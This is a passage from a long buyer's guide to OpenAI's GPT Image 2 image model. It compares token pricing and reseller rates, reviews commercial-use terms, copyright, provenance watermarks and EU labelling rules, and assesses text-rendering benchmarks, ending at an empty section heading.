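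OpenAI's warning that high fidelity can increase the number of input tokens gives the opposite impression. The warning would be true compared with an older model at low fidelity, which used only 194 tokens for the same photograph. But according to the thread, GPT Image 1.5 ignored the low setting.

### Checking an estimate against the bill

OpenAI publishes the token rates, the Batch discount, the regional surcharge, the charge for partial images and the nine GPT Image 2 prices for its three standard sizes. For any other size, its calculator gives a token count. The output formula is reverse-engineered, but it reproduces all nine published prices and gives exactly the 13,342 tokens that OpenAI reported for Willison's raccoon picture.

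The input formula is less certain because the developer inferred it from reported token counts alone. It fits many of those counts, including the ones for 40 image sizes that the thread provides for testing other people's code. Many of these are unusual sizes, such as 512 pixels wide and one pixel high, chosen to show where the count jumps. But OpenAI could change the formula without announcing it.

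The real token counts are in the reply's usage field. For the first request in the previous section, this code turns them into dollars:

```python
u = made.usage
dollars = (5 * u.input_tokens_details.text_tokens
           + 8 * u.input_tokens_details.image_tokens
           + 30 * u.output_tokens) / 1_000_000
```

The output count for that picture should be 1,372. If it isn't, OpenAI may have changed the formula, or the request may have left size or quality on auto. The reply also includes the size and quality the API used, so you can tell which.

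To test the input formula, a developer can send a typical photograph and request a low-quality 1440 × 480 edit, which uses 54 output tokens. The size and quality of the output image don't affect the input token count, so the result also applies to more expensive edits. The test costs less than 1.5 cents.

In the Responses API, the usage field doesn't show which image inputs got the cached rate. On 29 June, the developer sent 23 images in one edit, seven more than the documented limit. The API accepted them and the model used them, but the usage field reported zero image input tokens. The developer couldn't check the charge in OpenAI's usage dashboard because it wasn't showing image requests at the time. A shop that makes thousands of edits should add up its logged token counts each month and compare the total with OpenAI's invoice.

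## Comparing what the platforms charge

Most platforms sell GPT Image 2 at or very near OpenAI's rates, so 10,000 medium-quality square images a month cost about $530 from OpenAI, fal or Pixazo. A few sellers advertise much lower prices without explaining how, and subscriptions can cost much more. Generating small low-quality images and enlarging them, as fal suggests, is much cheaper than generating high-quality 4K images, but enlarging an image won't fix a misspelled label in it.

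### How sellers set their prices

The simplest method is to pass OpenAI's token rates on to the customer, as GMI Cloud does. fal also charges by the token and rounds each total up to the next hundredth of a cent.

Gateways can list different prices for GPT Image 2 even when they charge the same rates. Vercel, a web hosting company with a gateway to many models, lists input at $5 per million tokens, while OpenRouter, another gateway, lists it at $8 on its GPT Image 2 page. OpenAI charges $5 for text input and $8 for image input, so Vercel isn't cheaper.

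Pixazo charges a fixed price per image for each combination of quality and shape. It says editing costs the same as generating, which would make reference images free. Atlas Cloud (2026), another reseller, charges a flat $0.008 per image regardless of quality.

Other sellers use credits, which the buyer has to convert to dollars. Picsart, a photo-editing company, charges 1, 2 or 5 credits for a low-, medium- or high-quality image. Its smallest monthly plan costs $5 for 1,000 credits, so a medium-quality image costs:

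$$2 \text{ credits} \times \frac{\$5.00}{1{,}000 \text{ credits}} = \$0.010$$

Bought once instead of monthly, the same 1,000 credits cost $7.50, and the image costs 1.5 cents.

Subscriptions charge the same fee whether or not the customer uses the credits. According to ImagineArt's *GPT Image 2 Pricing and Cost Breakdown*, a medium-quality square image on its website takes 30 credits. That is 13.5 cents on the $9 plan, which has 2,000 credits, and 7.5 cents on the $250 plan, which has 100,000. Unused credits expire each month, so a customer on the $250 plan who makes 2,500 images instead of the 3,333 it allows pays 10 cents per image.

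### The price of one square image

These are the prices for a 1024 × 1024 image without a reference image. The Vercel prices are Vercel's token rates multiplied by OpenAI's token counts, and the Picsart and ImagineArt prices are converted from credits to dollars.

| Seller | Date of price | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fal | 3 December 2026 | $0.006 | $0.053 | $0.211 |
| Pixazo | Undated, May 2026 or later | $0.006 | $0.053 | $0.211 |
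| Vercel | 1 December 2026 | $0.006 | $0.053 | $0.211 |
| Segmind | 22 April 2026 | $0.01 | $0.06 | $0.22 |
| Pollo AI | 2 December 2026 | Not in its documentation | Not in its documentation | Not in its documentation |
| Atlas Cloud | 4 May 2026 | $0.008 | $0.008 | $0.008 |
| Picsart, $5 plan | Undated | $0.005 | $0.010 | $0.025 |
| ImagineArt, $250 plan | Undated | $0.015 | $0.075 | $0.270 |

Segmind lists OpenAI's token rates, but the 18 costs it measured are slightly higher, each matching OpenAI's price rounded up to the next whole cent. If Segmind also rounds its bills this way, a low-quality square image costs 70% more than at OpenAI and a medium-quality one 14% more. A buyer could check by generating 100 low-quality square images and seeing whether the balance falls by about 60 cents or by a dollar.

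According to Pollo AI's *Pricing*, an $80 top-up buys about 800 images, or 10 cents each. Pollo AI doesn't say which model or quality setting that estimate assumes, so it isn't a price for GPT Image 2.

### A budget for 10,000 images a month

A shop that makes 10,000 medium-quality square images a month, each from a 60-token prompt, would pay $526.80 for the output and $3.00 for the prompts at OpenAI's standard rates, or $529.80 in total. On fal, rounding would add 20 cents to that total.

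If the shop also sends one 1024 × 1024 photograph with each request, each photograph adds 1,024 input tokens. This adds $81.92 a month, for a total of $611.72, which agrees with the 6.1 cents per edit that fal listed in August.

| Route | No reference image | One reference image |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $530 | $612 |
| OpenAI, Batch | $265 | $306 |
| fal | $530 | $612 |
| Vercel | $530 | $612 |
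| Pixazo | $530 | $530, if edits cost the same |
| Segmind | $530, or $600 if it rounds up | $612, or $700 if it rounds up |
| Pollo AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| ImagineArt | $750 for three $250 plans | Unknown |
| Picsart | $90 on its 20,000-credit plan | Unknown |
| Atlas Cloud | $80 | $80 |

Pixazo could save the shop $82 a month on edits, but if Pixazo pays OpenAI's standard rates, it would lose money on each edit. The shop should confirm the price with a few test edits before relying on it.

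Pollo AI offers 20% off GPT Image 2 to customers who top up $5,000. If its normal price matched fal's, the discount would bring the monthly bill for images without references down to $424. But a shop that topped up in early December would spend just over $900 on GPT Image 2 before OpenAI shuts the model down in February, leaving about $4,000 for other models.

### Low quality plus an upscaler

For this method, fal suggests starting with an image about 1,024 pixels wide. To get exactly 3840 × 2160, a developer can request a 1280 × 720 image and triple its width and height. At low quality, the 1280 × 720 image uses 106 output tokens and costs 0.3 cents.

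Most of the money goes on the upscaler. fal's *10 Best Image-to-Image Upscalers in 2026* (2026) lists Topaz Precision at $0.08 per 24 megapixels of output. A 4K image has about 8.29 megapixels, so enlarging it costs:

$$8.29 \times \frac{\$0.08}{24} = \$0.028$$

The table adds the price of this step to the price of a 1280 × 720 image. For comparison, the last row gives the price of a 4K image generated directly by GPT Image 2.

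| Method | Upscaling | Total, starting at low quality | Total, starting at high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz Precision | $0.028 | $0.031 | $0.141 |
| Topaz Generative, Wonder 3.5 | $0.083 | $0.086 | $0.197 |
| Clarity Upscaler | $0.249 | $0.252 | $0.362 |
| Topaz Creative, Bloom 2 | $0.332 | $0.335 | $0.445 |
| Native 4K, no upscaler | None | $0.011 | $0.400 |

fal is right that the method can cost much less than a high-quality 4K image. With Topaz Precision, the price falls from 40 cents to about 3. But a low-quality 4K image straight from the model costs only 1.1 cents, about a third as much as the two-step version. A buyer who is happy with low quality should try that first, even though OpenAI calls the size experimental.

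Recraft Crisp costs a flat 0.4 cents, which would bring the two-step total down to 0.7 cents. But it has no output size setting, so the result may not be 4K.

The choice of upscaler can also eliminate most of the saving. Segmind's *ClarityAI Crystal Upscaler Pricing* lists $0.135 for outputs up to 8 megapixels and $0.27 for outputs up to 16. A 4K image is just over 8 megapixels, so upscaling to that size probably costs $0.27. Outputs between 16 and 25 megapixels cost $0.54, which is more than a native 4K image costs.

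### What an upscaler can't restore

An upscaler works only from the small image. A letter 27 pixels tall in a native 4K image would be 9 pixels tall at 1280 × 720, which may be too small for the model to draw properly. If the letter is drawn wrong, a precision upscaler would sharpen it without correcting it.

Generative upscalers invent detail, which can make text worse. In *TGSR*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) degraded pictures whose text they knew, then enlarged them with four diffusion upscalers. A vision model read more than 3.2 million pieces of text in the results, and the researchers labelled text as hallucinated when the reading didn't match the original.

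They found that the upscaler can make errors when the small image contains too little information or when the font or script is unfamiliar. Their method detects doubtful text during upscaling and steers those areas towards a plain enlargement, which may leave the text blurry instead of wrong. This improved the precision of text recognition by up to 17.68 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues didn't test the upscalers in fal's list or images from GPT Image 2. Their originals also had correct text to recover, which a low-quality generated image may never have had. For small lettering, fal recommends Topaz Precision's Text Refine model, which is sensible if the letters are already right. If they're wrong, it's better to generate the image again at a higher quality or add the text in a design program.

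### Claims to be the cheapest

Pixazo promises "the cheapest way" to use GPT Image 2, but in its own comparison OpenAI's Batch mode is the cheapest option, and Pixazo and OpenAI charge the same for immediate results. Pixazo also says fal's lowest price is $0.01, twice its own price of $0.005. fal advertises "$0.01/image", but that figure is rounded, and its detailed price table lists $0.005 for a low-quality portrait image, the same as Pixazo's price.

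WaveSpeedAI, another reseller, says its prices are "typically at parity with or below" OpenAI's. It lists a starting price of 6 cents for both generation and editing. That's slightly below OpenAI's price for a medium-quality square edit with one reference image, but ten times OpenAI's price for a low-quality square image. If 6 cents is the minimum, the claim is wrong for cheap images.

Pollo AI says it's "cheaper than Fal AI", but its documentation gives no figure to support this. For the claim to be true, Pollo AI would also have to charge less than OpenAI, because fal's rates are almost exactly the same as OpenAI's.

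Atlas Cloud's and Picsart's prices are harder to explain. Atlas Cloud's price of 0.8 cents is more than OpenAI charges for a low-quality square image but only about a twenty-sixth of the high-quality price. Picsart sells a high-quality image for about 2.5 cents, while OpenAI charges 21.1 cents, or 10.5 in Batch. These sellers may be subsidizing the model to attract customers, or they may have a private deal with OpenAI. They could also be supplying smaller or lower-quality images, or using an unofficial route like the one behind APIYI's three-cent offer.

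New customers can test Atlas Cloud and Picsart for free. Atlas Cloud gives them $1, enough for 125 images, and Picsart gives them 200 credits, enough for 40 images at high quality. A good test is to generate a high-quality image full of small text and compare it with OpenAI's result for the same prompt. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the seller delivers the dimensions it charges for.

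### Costs missing from the price tables

fal says customers pay only for successful outputs, but according to its FAQ, an invalid request may still cost money if processing had already begun. Content-policy blocks share an error code with invalid requests, so a blocked request might appear on the bill too. According to Atlas Cloud's *Refunds & Failed Tasks*, Atlas Cloud returns the money it set aside for an image if the task fails or times out.

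Discarded images also add to the bill. If the shop rejects a quarter of the images it generates, 10,000 usable ones cost about $706 at OpenAI's rates instead of $530.

Prepaid balances tie up money. According to OpenAI's *What is prepaid billing*, credits expire after a year and are non-refundable. fal's purchased credits last 365 days, and it locks an account when the balance falls below a set threshold, which would stop a catalogue job halfway through. Pollo AI's smallest top-up is $80, and Picsart's unused monthly credits don't roll over.

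The default quality setting is probably the most expensive surprise. Pollo AI and GMI Cloud default to medium, but fal defaults to high. Apiframe's *Credit Costs* lists 6 credits for medium and 16 for either high or auto, so auto always costs the maximum at that reseller. A shop that moves from Pollo AI to fal and forgets to set the quality would pay about $2,110 for its 10,000 square images instead of $530.

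## Checking the right to use the images commercially

OpenAI treats a business that buys GPT Image 2 images directly from it as the owner of those images, and will cover some infringement claims over them. fal also allows commercial use, but its standard terms do not assign ownership of the images to the customer or offer similar cover. An image made from a prompt alone probably has no copyright in the United States, whichever company supplies it, so competitors could copy it.

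### What "commercial use" leaves open

A supplier that permits "commercial use" has only agreed not to object when a shop sells the image. The shop needs answers to four questions:

- May it sell the image under its contract with the supplier?
- Does the shop or the supplier own the image?
- Does copyright let the shop stop other people copying it?
- Does selling it infringe anyone else's rights?

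A supplier's permission to sell an image doesn't guarantee that the image has copyright or that it doesn't infringe someone else's rights. Anyone may copy an image that has no copyright, even if the supplier has transferred all its rights to a shop. And if the image happens to match a film studio's cartoon character, the studio can still sue, because it never agreed to the supplier's contract.

### OpenAI's terms

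OpenAI's current business agreement is dated 1 January 2026. According to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, the customer "owns all Output", and OpenAI transfers its own rights in that output, "if any". If an image has no copyright, OpenAI therefore has no copyright to transfer.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement has the same ownership clause. It doesn't prohibit selling images, but it does set several limits, which a buyer should compare with the current text:

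- Other customers may receive similar images, and this customer has no claim to those.
- Customers can't use the service or its output to break the law, OpenAI's policies or other people's rights.
- With some exceptions, they can't use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's. A shop could sell its pictures as prints but couldn't train a rival image generator on them.
- They can't resell access to their account, or buy, sell or transfer API keys.

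The rule on keys may prohibit customers from using their own OpenAI key through fal, because including the key in a request to fal could count as transferring it to a third party. It's worth asking OpenAI first.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, last updated on 13 November 2026, also forbid customers from using its image and video input features to reproduce anyone's likeness without express consent and all necessary rights. A shop that turned a press photograph of a singer into a poster without the singer's consent would break this rule even if the photographer had agreed.

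### When OpenAI covers a claim

OpenAI gives its API customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost if somebody claims that using or distributing an image infringes their intellectual property. Under the May 2025 agreement, the indemnity has no financial cap, and OpenAI can't materially weaken it without the customer's written consent. In return, the customer has to report a claim promptly and let OpenAI run the defence.

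OpenAI lists six exclusions. The examples in the table are illustrations of how each might affect a poster shop.

| OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if | Example |
|---|---|
| The customer knew, or should have known, that the image was likely to infringe | The prompt named a famous character |
| The customer disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant filters or safety features | Possibly, the shop set moderation to low |
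| Someone modified the image or combined it with products or services from outside OpenAI | The shop enlarged it with another company's upscaler |
| The customer had no right to use the input | The reference image was another artist's drawing |
| The claim concerns trademarks and the customer used the image in trade | The poster includes something close to a brand's logo |
| The disputed material came from a "Third Party Offering" | Possibly, the image included content from another company's app |

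The exclusion for modified images could affect almost any shop, because cropping a landscape picture to a square, removing its background and adding text in a design program all change the output. For claims about its services rather than a customer's images, OpenAI excludes cover only "to the extent" that the claim arises from a modification or combination. The exclusion for images has no such limit, so OpenAI could argue that even a harmless crop removes the cover. A court might disagree, but the shop should keep the original file and a record of the request, which would at least show that the disputed part was there before anyone edited the image.

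The trademark exclusion is also broad, since selling posters is use in trade. OpenAI's indemnities also exclude previews, so images that a shop made with transparent backgrounds during the August and September preview probably aren't covered.

Under the 2025 agreement, the customer must in turn cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over the customer's content or over a use that broke the agreement. A shop that deliberately copied a brand could therefore have to pay OpenAI's lawyers as well as its own.

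### What a fal customer receives

fal's model page gives the licence as "Commercial use via fal Partner agreement", which is a reasonable basis for selling the images. But the agreement is presumably between fal and the model's supplier, so a customer who hasn't seen it doesn't know what limits it contains.

The customer's own contract is fal's *Terms of Service*, last updated on 8 September 2026. fal grants access for "personal or internal business use". This limits how customers may use the service, and a shop that makes its own posters should be within that limit. If a website lets shoppers type their own prompts, its operator must make sure they are adults and, under *API Services*, fal's extra terms for API customers, must get them to accept similar conditions. The operator is also responsible to fal for what the shoppers do.

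fal also bars customers from providing the service "for the benefit of any third party" and from systematically retrieving content from it to build a collection or database. Read literally, these restrictions could apply to a designer who makes posters for clients, or to a company building a library of stock images. fal may not intend that, but either business should get permission in writing.

fal says that customers own what they put in and that fal owns the service. Neither clause assigns the finished images to anyone. fal does treat images it generates for a customer as that customer's confidential information, which suggests that it doesn't regard them as its own. In the API terms, it declines to promise that an image will give the customer any intellectual property rights. (The matching sentence in the main terms has "Company", meaning fal, where the API terms have "Client". That looks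 like a drafting error.) The lack of a written transfer may never trouble a small shop, but a publisher that wants to buy the design could ask for one.

fal doesn't promise that images will be original or free of infringement either. In its API terms, it requires customers to cover its losses from claims related to their use of the platform. It also limits its own liability to $50 or whatever the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A shop that had spent $30 on images could normally recover at most $50 from fal, even if it had to destroy a thousand printed posters.

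OpenAI's restrictions can still apply to fal's customers. fal warns that third-party models may come with additional terms, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers to break them. fal itself also bans using a third-party model's output to train competing AI, and it prohibits content that "closely mimics" the material used to train a third-party model. Customers can't reliably check whether an image breaks this last rule because OpenAI hasn't published GPT Image 2's training images.

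OpenAI gives its indemnity to its own API customers, so someone who signs up only with fal is bound by OpenAI's restrictions but isn't covered by the indemnity. A fal customer who supplies their own OpenAI key has a stronger claim to own the images, since OpenAI's agreement with them should apply. Whether the indemnity covers them is less certain, because the images also pass through a service that OpenAI doesn't provide.

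fal's terms leave room for separate written agreements with customers. A company that plans to sell a lot of images should ask fal's sales team for an ownership clause and an indemnity before it commits.

### Pixazo and Pollo AI

Pixazo and Pollo AI customers should look for the same protections. Pixazo's customers use Pixazo's access to OpenAI, so any rights OpenAI assigns would go first to Pixazo, which would have to pass them on. Buying through either company doesn't make someone an OpenAI API customer, so OpenAI's indemnity doesn't come with the purchase.

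Before selling anything, a buyer should ask the supplier whether it will cover an infringement claim, who owns the images, and whether those answers will still hold after the account closes. Some image services reserve commercial use for paying customers, so a buyer who starts on free credit should also ask whether images made with it come with the same rights as paid ones, and whether upgrading later changes those rights. An emailed answer that names GPT Image 2 is more useful than a "commercial use" badge, and the buyer should keep it with a dated copy of the terms.

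### Does copyright protect the image?

In the United States, copyright protects what a human contributes. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors, at least with the tools then generally available. Writing a longer prompt or trying many versions doesn't change that.

The courts also require a human author for copyright. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. Because Thaler's application claimed no human authorship, the appeals court didn't decide how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated image for it to be copyrighted.

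According to the Copyright Office's report, a person's own drawing remains protected where it is still visible in the AI's version. Copyright can also cover a creative arrangement of images and text, or creative changes that someone makes to an AI-generated image. In each case, it covers only the human part, and anyone applying to register the work has to disclose any significant AI-generated material.

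OpenAI customers who edit an image enough to gain some copyright may lose OpenAI's indemnity. Drawing the character by hand and sending the drawing as a reference image avoids that problem, because the human work comes before the output.

British law offers more protection, at least as written. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a computer-generated work with no human author can have copyright for 50 years. The copyright normally belongs to the person who made "the arrangements necessary" to create the work. That might be the shop that wrote the prompt, though the company that built the model could argue otherwise. Lawyers also disagree about whether a work without a human author can be original enough to qualify. The British government consulted on abolishing this protection in December 2024, so a seller should check the current law before relying on it.

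### The marks in the file

In November, OpenAI said that images from its API contain two marks:

- **Content Credentials** are signed metadata, stored with the picture, that record which tool made it and when. They follow an open standard called C2PA.
- **SynthID** is an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. It is part of the picture itself, so it can survive some changes that remove metadata.

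Neither mark identifies the customer or contains the prompt. Neither shows who owns the picture.

GPT Image 2 should have both marks, but OpenAI excludes models that it plans to retire soon, such as gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. OpenAI doesn't name gpt-image-2 as an example, but that model shuts down in only two months, so a shop that depends on the marks should test a recent file.

OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, describes an API for doing this. With version 2.52.0 or later of OpenAI's Python library, the check should look like this:

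```python
with open("poster.png", "rb") as f:
    check = client.content_provenance_checks.create(
        file=("poster.png", f, "image/png"))

for result in check.results:
    print(result.type, result.outcome)
```

The reply gives separate results for the metadata and the watermark. In OpenAI's sample reply, the API finds the metadata but not the watermark, so a program shouldn't assume that both are missing when one is. OpenAI also has a web page for checking files without code.

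A screenshot or file conversion can strip the metadata, and heavy cropping or compression can make the watermark undetectable. The upscaling method in the previous section creates a new file with new pixels, so a shop that uses it should test both the original and the enlarged version.

It's less clear which marks images from fal carry. On *Verify*, its page for checking files, fal says it adds its own Content Credentials and invisible watermark to everything from its "hosted applications". It can't verify content from other providers. A partner probably hosts GPT Image 2, so its images might not have fal's marks. They might also lack OpenAI's watermark if fal gets the model from Microsoft, because OpenAI says watermark coverage on Microsoft's Azure cloud varies by model.

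A customer can find out by downloading one image from fal and running it, unedited, through both companies' checks. fal keeps an uploaded file at a public link for up to an hour, so the test image shouldn't be an unreleased design. If fal has replaced OpenAI's metadata with its own, OpenAI's check should report "not_detected" for the metadata, but it may still list fal as the issuer and could find the watermark.

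### The EU's labelling rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the company that provides an AI system and the business that uses it, called the deployer. Under Article 50, providers of image generators must mark their output so that software can detect that AI made it. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must tell people that AI generated or altered it. A shop can be a deployer even though it has no technical control over the model.

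Both rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). GPT Image 2 had been on sale since April, so it qualified for the extension, which has now expired.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the extension as though it might also cover deployers. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* reads it more narrowly and says the deadline for labelling deepfakes didn't move. The difference matters only for images a shop published between August and December.

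The code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that signatories must currently use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images that people will share online. OpenAI uses both. The Commission's guidelines are less strict and let a provider use a single technique if it works well enough.

The deepfake rule requires a shop to label an AI image only if it resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely looks authentic. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidelines exclude unrealistic content, but they require a business to consider how children, older people and less experienced internet users might see the image. A cartoon animal shouldn't need a label, but a realistic "photograph" of a real city during a flood that never happened would.

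Product pictures are harder to judge because the definition of a deepfake includes objects. If the coffee seller changes the table under a real bag, buyers still see what they will receive. If the model adds a resealable strip the bag doesn't have, the picture could mislead buyers about the product. It might count as a deepfake, and it could break consumer law whether or not it is labelled as AI-generated.

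A label must be visible without special tools, so an invisible watermark doesn't count. It must also appear by the time someone first sees the picture. For a poster sold online, the label belongs in the product listing, since a note on the back would reach the buyer too late. The EU provides an icon with the letters "AI", but a shop can use an equivalent label. For work that is clearly artistic, satirical or fictional, the shop must still disclose a deepfake but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the picture.

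### Two posters from the same shop

Suppose a shop uses fal to make two cartoon posters from prompts alone. One shows a character the shop invented, a fox in a yellow raincoat. The other shows a tiger that most buyers would recognize as a cereal brand's mascot.

| Question | Fox | Tiger |
|---|---|---|
| May the shop sell it under fal's terms? | Yes | No, if it violates the brand's copyright or trademark, as it probably does |
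| Who owns it, the shop or fal? | Probably the shop, but fal doesn't assign it in writing | The same, but the brand keeps its rights in the mascot |
| Can the shop stop copies? | Probably not in the US; possibly in the UK | Probably not in the US, and the brand could object to copies anyway |
| Does it infringe someone else's rights? | Probably not, unless it resembles an existing character | Probably yes, without a licence or a legal defence |

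The fox is a sensible product, but the shop should run a reverse image search before printing it, because the model could have produced something close to an existing character without anyone asking for it. If the fox will be the shop's mascot, someone should draw it by hand and use the drawing as a reference image, which would give the shop some copyright to enforce. The shop could also register the fox's name or image as a trademark if it uses them to identify its goods.

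The choice of supplier matters for the fox because OpenAI gives direct customers written ownership of the image and an indemnity, at almost exactly the same price as fal. If an illustrator later claimed that the fox copied her character, OpenAI might pay for the defence, provided the shop hadn't known about the character and none of the other exclusions applied. If the shop had used fal, it would have to pay for its own defence and might have to cover fal's costs too.

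Switching suppliers wouldn't solve the trademark problem with the tiger. The shop should have known that the picture was likely to infringe, and OpenAI excludes trademark claims over images used in trade. The moderation filter isn't a legal check, and an "AI-generated" label wouldn't give the shop permission to use the mascot. If the poster is a parody, the shop may have a defence in some countries, but it should speak to a lawyer before printing. Otherwise it needs a licence from the brand or a tiger that doesn't resemble the mascot.

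## Testing whether the images are good enough

GPT Image 2 puts text into pictures far more reliably than the previous version, but sellers cite no test for their figure of over 99% accuracy. In the most relevant benchmark, about one image in six did not get full marks. The model does much worse at rearranging a layout or getting quantities right. A buyer will learn more from running 100 of their own prompts at all three quality settings, which costs about $27 in total.

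### The 99% claim

In its explainer, published before the launch, fal writes that text accuracy "reportedly jumps from 90–95% to over 99%", but doesn't say who reported the figure or how it was measured. The evidence on the page is testers' impressions and three pictures of the periodic table, one from each version of the model. Bind, which sells AI software, repeats "99%+ text rendering accuracy" without the "reportedly".

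fal also doesn't say what the 99% counts. If it means characters, and each one goes wrong independently, a poster with 200 characters has this chance of being perfect:

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

| 99% of what? | Perfect posters, at 200 characters in 35 words |
|---|---|
| Characters | 13% |
| Words | 70% |
| Whole posters | 99% |

In practice, errors probably come in clumps, such as one garbled line, so the first two rows may be too pessimistic. Short text is also much more likely to be correct. At 99% accuracy per character, the 12 characters of "Summit Roast" would all be correct 89% of the time. For 90% of 200-character posters to have no errors, the model would need to get about 99.95% of characters right.

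### What UltraText Bench measured

*UltraText Bench* (October 2026) comes closest to testing the claim. It has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, for pictures such as menus, receipts, posters and screens of code. Each prompt gives the exact text for 4 to 12 areas of the picture, and both the amount of text and the number of areas increase over three difficulty levels. English prompts average 490 characters at the lowest level and 2,387 at the highest, so even the easy ones require more text than most product pictures need.

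The researchers requested four images per prompt from GPT Image 2 at low quality. Safety filters blocked five images, which left 1,723. A model called Q-Judger then compared each image with the required text and gave it six scores from 0 to 100.

| Score | What it covers | Share of the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct characters, numbers and punctuation | 30% |
| Completeness | All the required text is there | 30% |
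| Readability | Sharpness and contrast | 30% |
| Position | Text is in the right part of the picture | 2.5% |
| Layout | Spacing and alignment | 2.5% |
| Scene integration | Text fits the surface it's on | 5% |

GPT Image 2 came first among 24 model configurations, with a composite score of 99.35. Google's Nano Banana 2 was second with 97.00. But only 1,440 of GPT Image 2's images (83.6%) got full marks on all six scores.

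Both figures can be true because the composite is an average, and a near miss barely lowers it. The other 283 images only had to average about 96 to produce that result. One of them, which shows a shampoo bottle with detailed product text but no product name, scored 91.6 even though a shop couldn't use it. Under this formula, an image with zero accuracy could still score 70.

So 83.6% is the more useful figure for a buyer, but it isn't the share of images with perfect text, because an image can lose a point for its layout even when every letter is right. Q-Judger also makes mistakes. It gave full marks to a picture of code with visibly garbled small print at the bottom, and zero for accuracy and completeness to a chat screenshot with relevant, readable messages. It doesn't produce a transcript, so nobody can check which words it compared. Ten people helped evaluate the scores, but the paper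 doesn't report how often they agreed with Q-Judger.

Even so, the model probably gets well over 99% of characters right. The average prompt has 944 characters, so if the model got each one right 99% of the time and errors were independent, only about one image in 13,000 would be perfect. Q-Judger would then have to be very inaccurate to give 1,440 images full marks. fal's number may therefore be too low, if it refers to characters.

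The improvement over GPT Image 1.5 depends heavily on the language. On the hardest Chinese prompts, GPT Image 1.5 scored 18.22 at high quality and GPT Image 2 scored 98.61 at low quality. On the easiest English prompts, they scored 97.28 and 99.73, so a shop that only needs short English labels may notice little difference. The benchmark didn't include GPT Image 2 at medium or high quality, so it doesn't show whether paying more would fix the remaining errors.

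### Layout, facts and quantities

OpenAI says its image models can still have trouble placing text precisely, keeping a character or brand element consistent across several images, and positioning elements exactly in a layout. *UltraText Bench* barely tests the last of these, since it divides the picture into only nine areas.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InfoEdit*, tested layout more directly. They took 1,000 infographics and wrote four edits for each. An edit succeeded only if the model made the requested change and kept the rest of the content intact, though other elements could move to make room. These are GPT Image 2's results:

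| Edit | Made the change | Kept the rest | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen a piece of text | 99.0% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Insert an element | 85.4% | 80.7% | 72.0% |
| Swap two or more blocks | 29.0% | 79.2% | 25.5% |
| Change the picture's shape | 96.3% | 65.1% | 64.4% |

GPT Image 2 averaged 62.0%, and Nano Banana Pro came second with 41.6%. An AI model did the grading here too, but Yang and colleagues checked its grades against the majority verdict of three human experts. The grades matched the experts' verdict 92% to 98% of the time on outputs from three of the image models, which makes these results easier to trust.

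A seller who turns a landscape banner into a portrait one can expect damage in about a third of cases, if the banner is as busy as these infographics. Swapping blocks fails more often, and drawing numbered boxes around them raised the success rate only to 32.9%. Editing the source file works much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, succeeded in 60.2% of swaps when given the infographic's HTML or PowerPoint source and a picture of the original.

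*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests facts and quantities with 801 deliberately difficult prompts, written with help from AI. One is for an image of 23 dice that add up to 131. GPT Image 2 met every hard requirement in 10.2% of the gradable tasks. The rate was 20.8% for text, 5.4% for world knowledge, and 5.2% for quantity and precision. Some world-knowledge tasks need live information, such as current air quality, which the model presumably can't look up from a plain image request.

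These scores don't predict how the model will do on an ordinary product photograph. On GenExam, an earlier benchmark with questions from subjects such as history, music and biology, GPT Image 2 scored 74.6% under a similarly strict rule.

*GenOlympiad* also suggests that rewriting prompts can help. When Hu, Bell and Zheng had a language model rewrite the prompts for GPT Image 2.5, the image model's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks where the image model had to work something out first, its score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. They didn't test this on GPT Image 2, but it's easy to try. A prompt for the dice should give the number on each die instead of leaving the arithmetic to the image model.

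### Preference rankings

Public rankings measure which pictures people like. Sites such as LM Arena turn visitors' blind votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A lead of *d* points should win this share of votes:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Shortly after launch, GPT Image 2 led the LM Arena ranking by over 240 points. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) calls this the largest gap in the leaderboard's history. Under the ranking's scoring formula, a lead that large means it should have won about 80% of votes against the runner-up.

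GPT Image 2 also led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* before GPT Image 2.5 came out. By September or early October, it was third with 1,171 points, behind the two GPT Image 2.5 models with 1,195 and 1,189. The 24-point gap means that voters should prefer the leader to GPT Image 2 only about 53% of the time. GPT Image 2.6 has launched since then, so GPT Image 2 may have slipped further.

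A high rank is weak evidence that a model follows instructions well. *GPT Image 2 in the AI Image Arena* (2026), a ranking by BudgetPixel, which sells access to image models, placed GPT Image 2 third of 25 overall in October. It ranked first for glamour but ninth of 24 for following the prompt. Nano Banana Pro was the best dedicated image model in *GenOlympiad*, but it ranks only near the middle in three public arenas.

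### How long an image takes

OpenAI says that complex prompts can take up to two minutes and that square images are usually the fastest. BudgetPixel measured a median of 59.3 seconds for a square image at its default settings, and 0.7% of 306 attempts failed for technical reasons. BudgetPixel charges 6 cents per image, which suggests that it uses the medium quality setting.

If fal's waits are similar, nearly half its images would take longer than the 60 seconds it promises for product photographs. fal also says its upscaling method is often faster than generating one image at high quality, but gives no timings for either.

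### A test to run before buying

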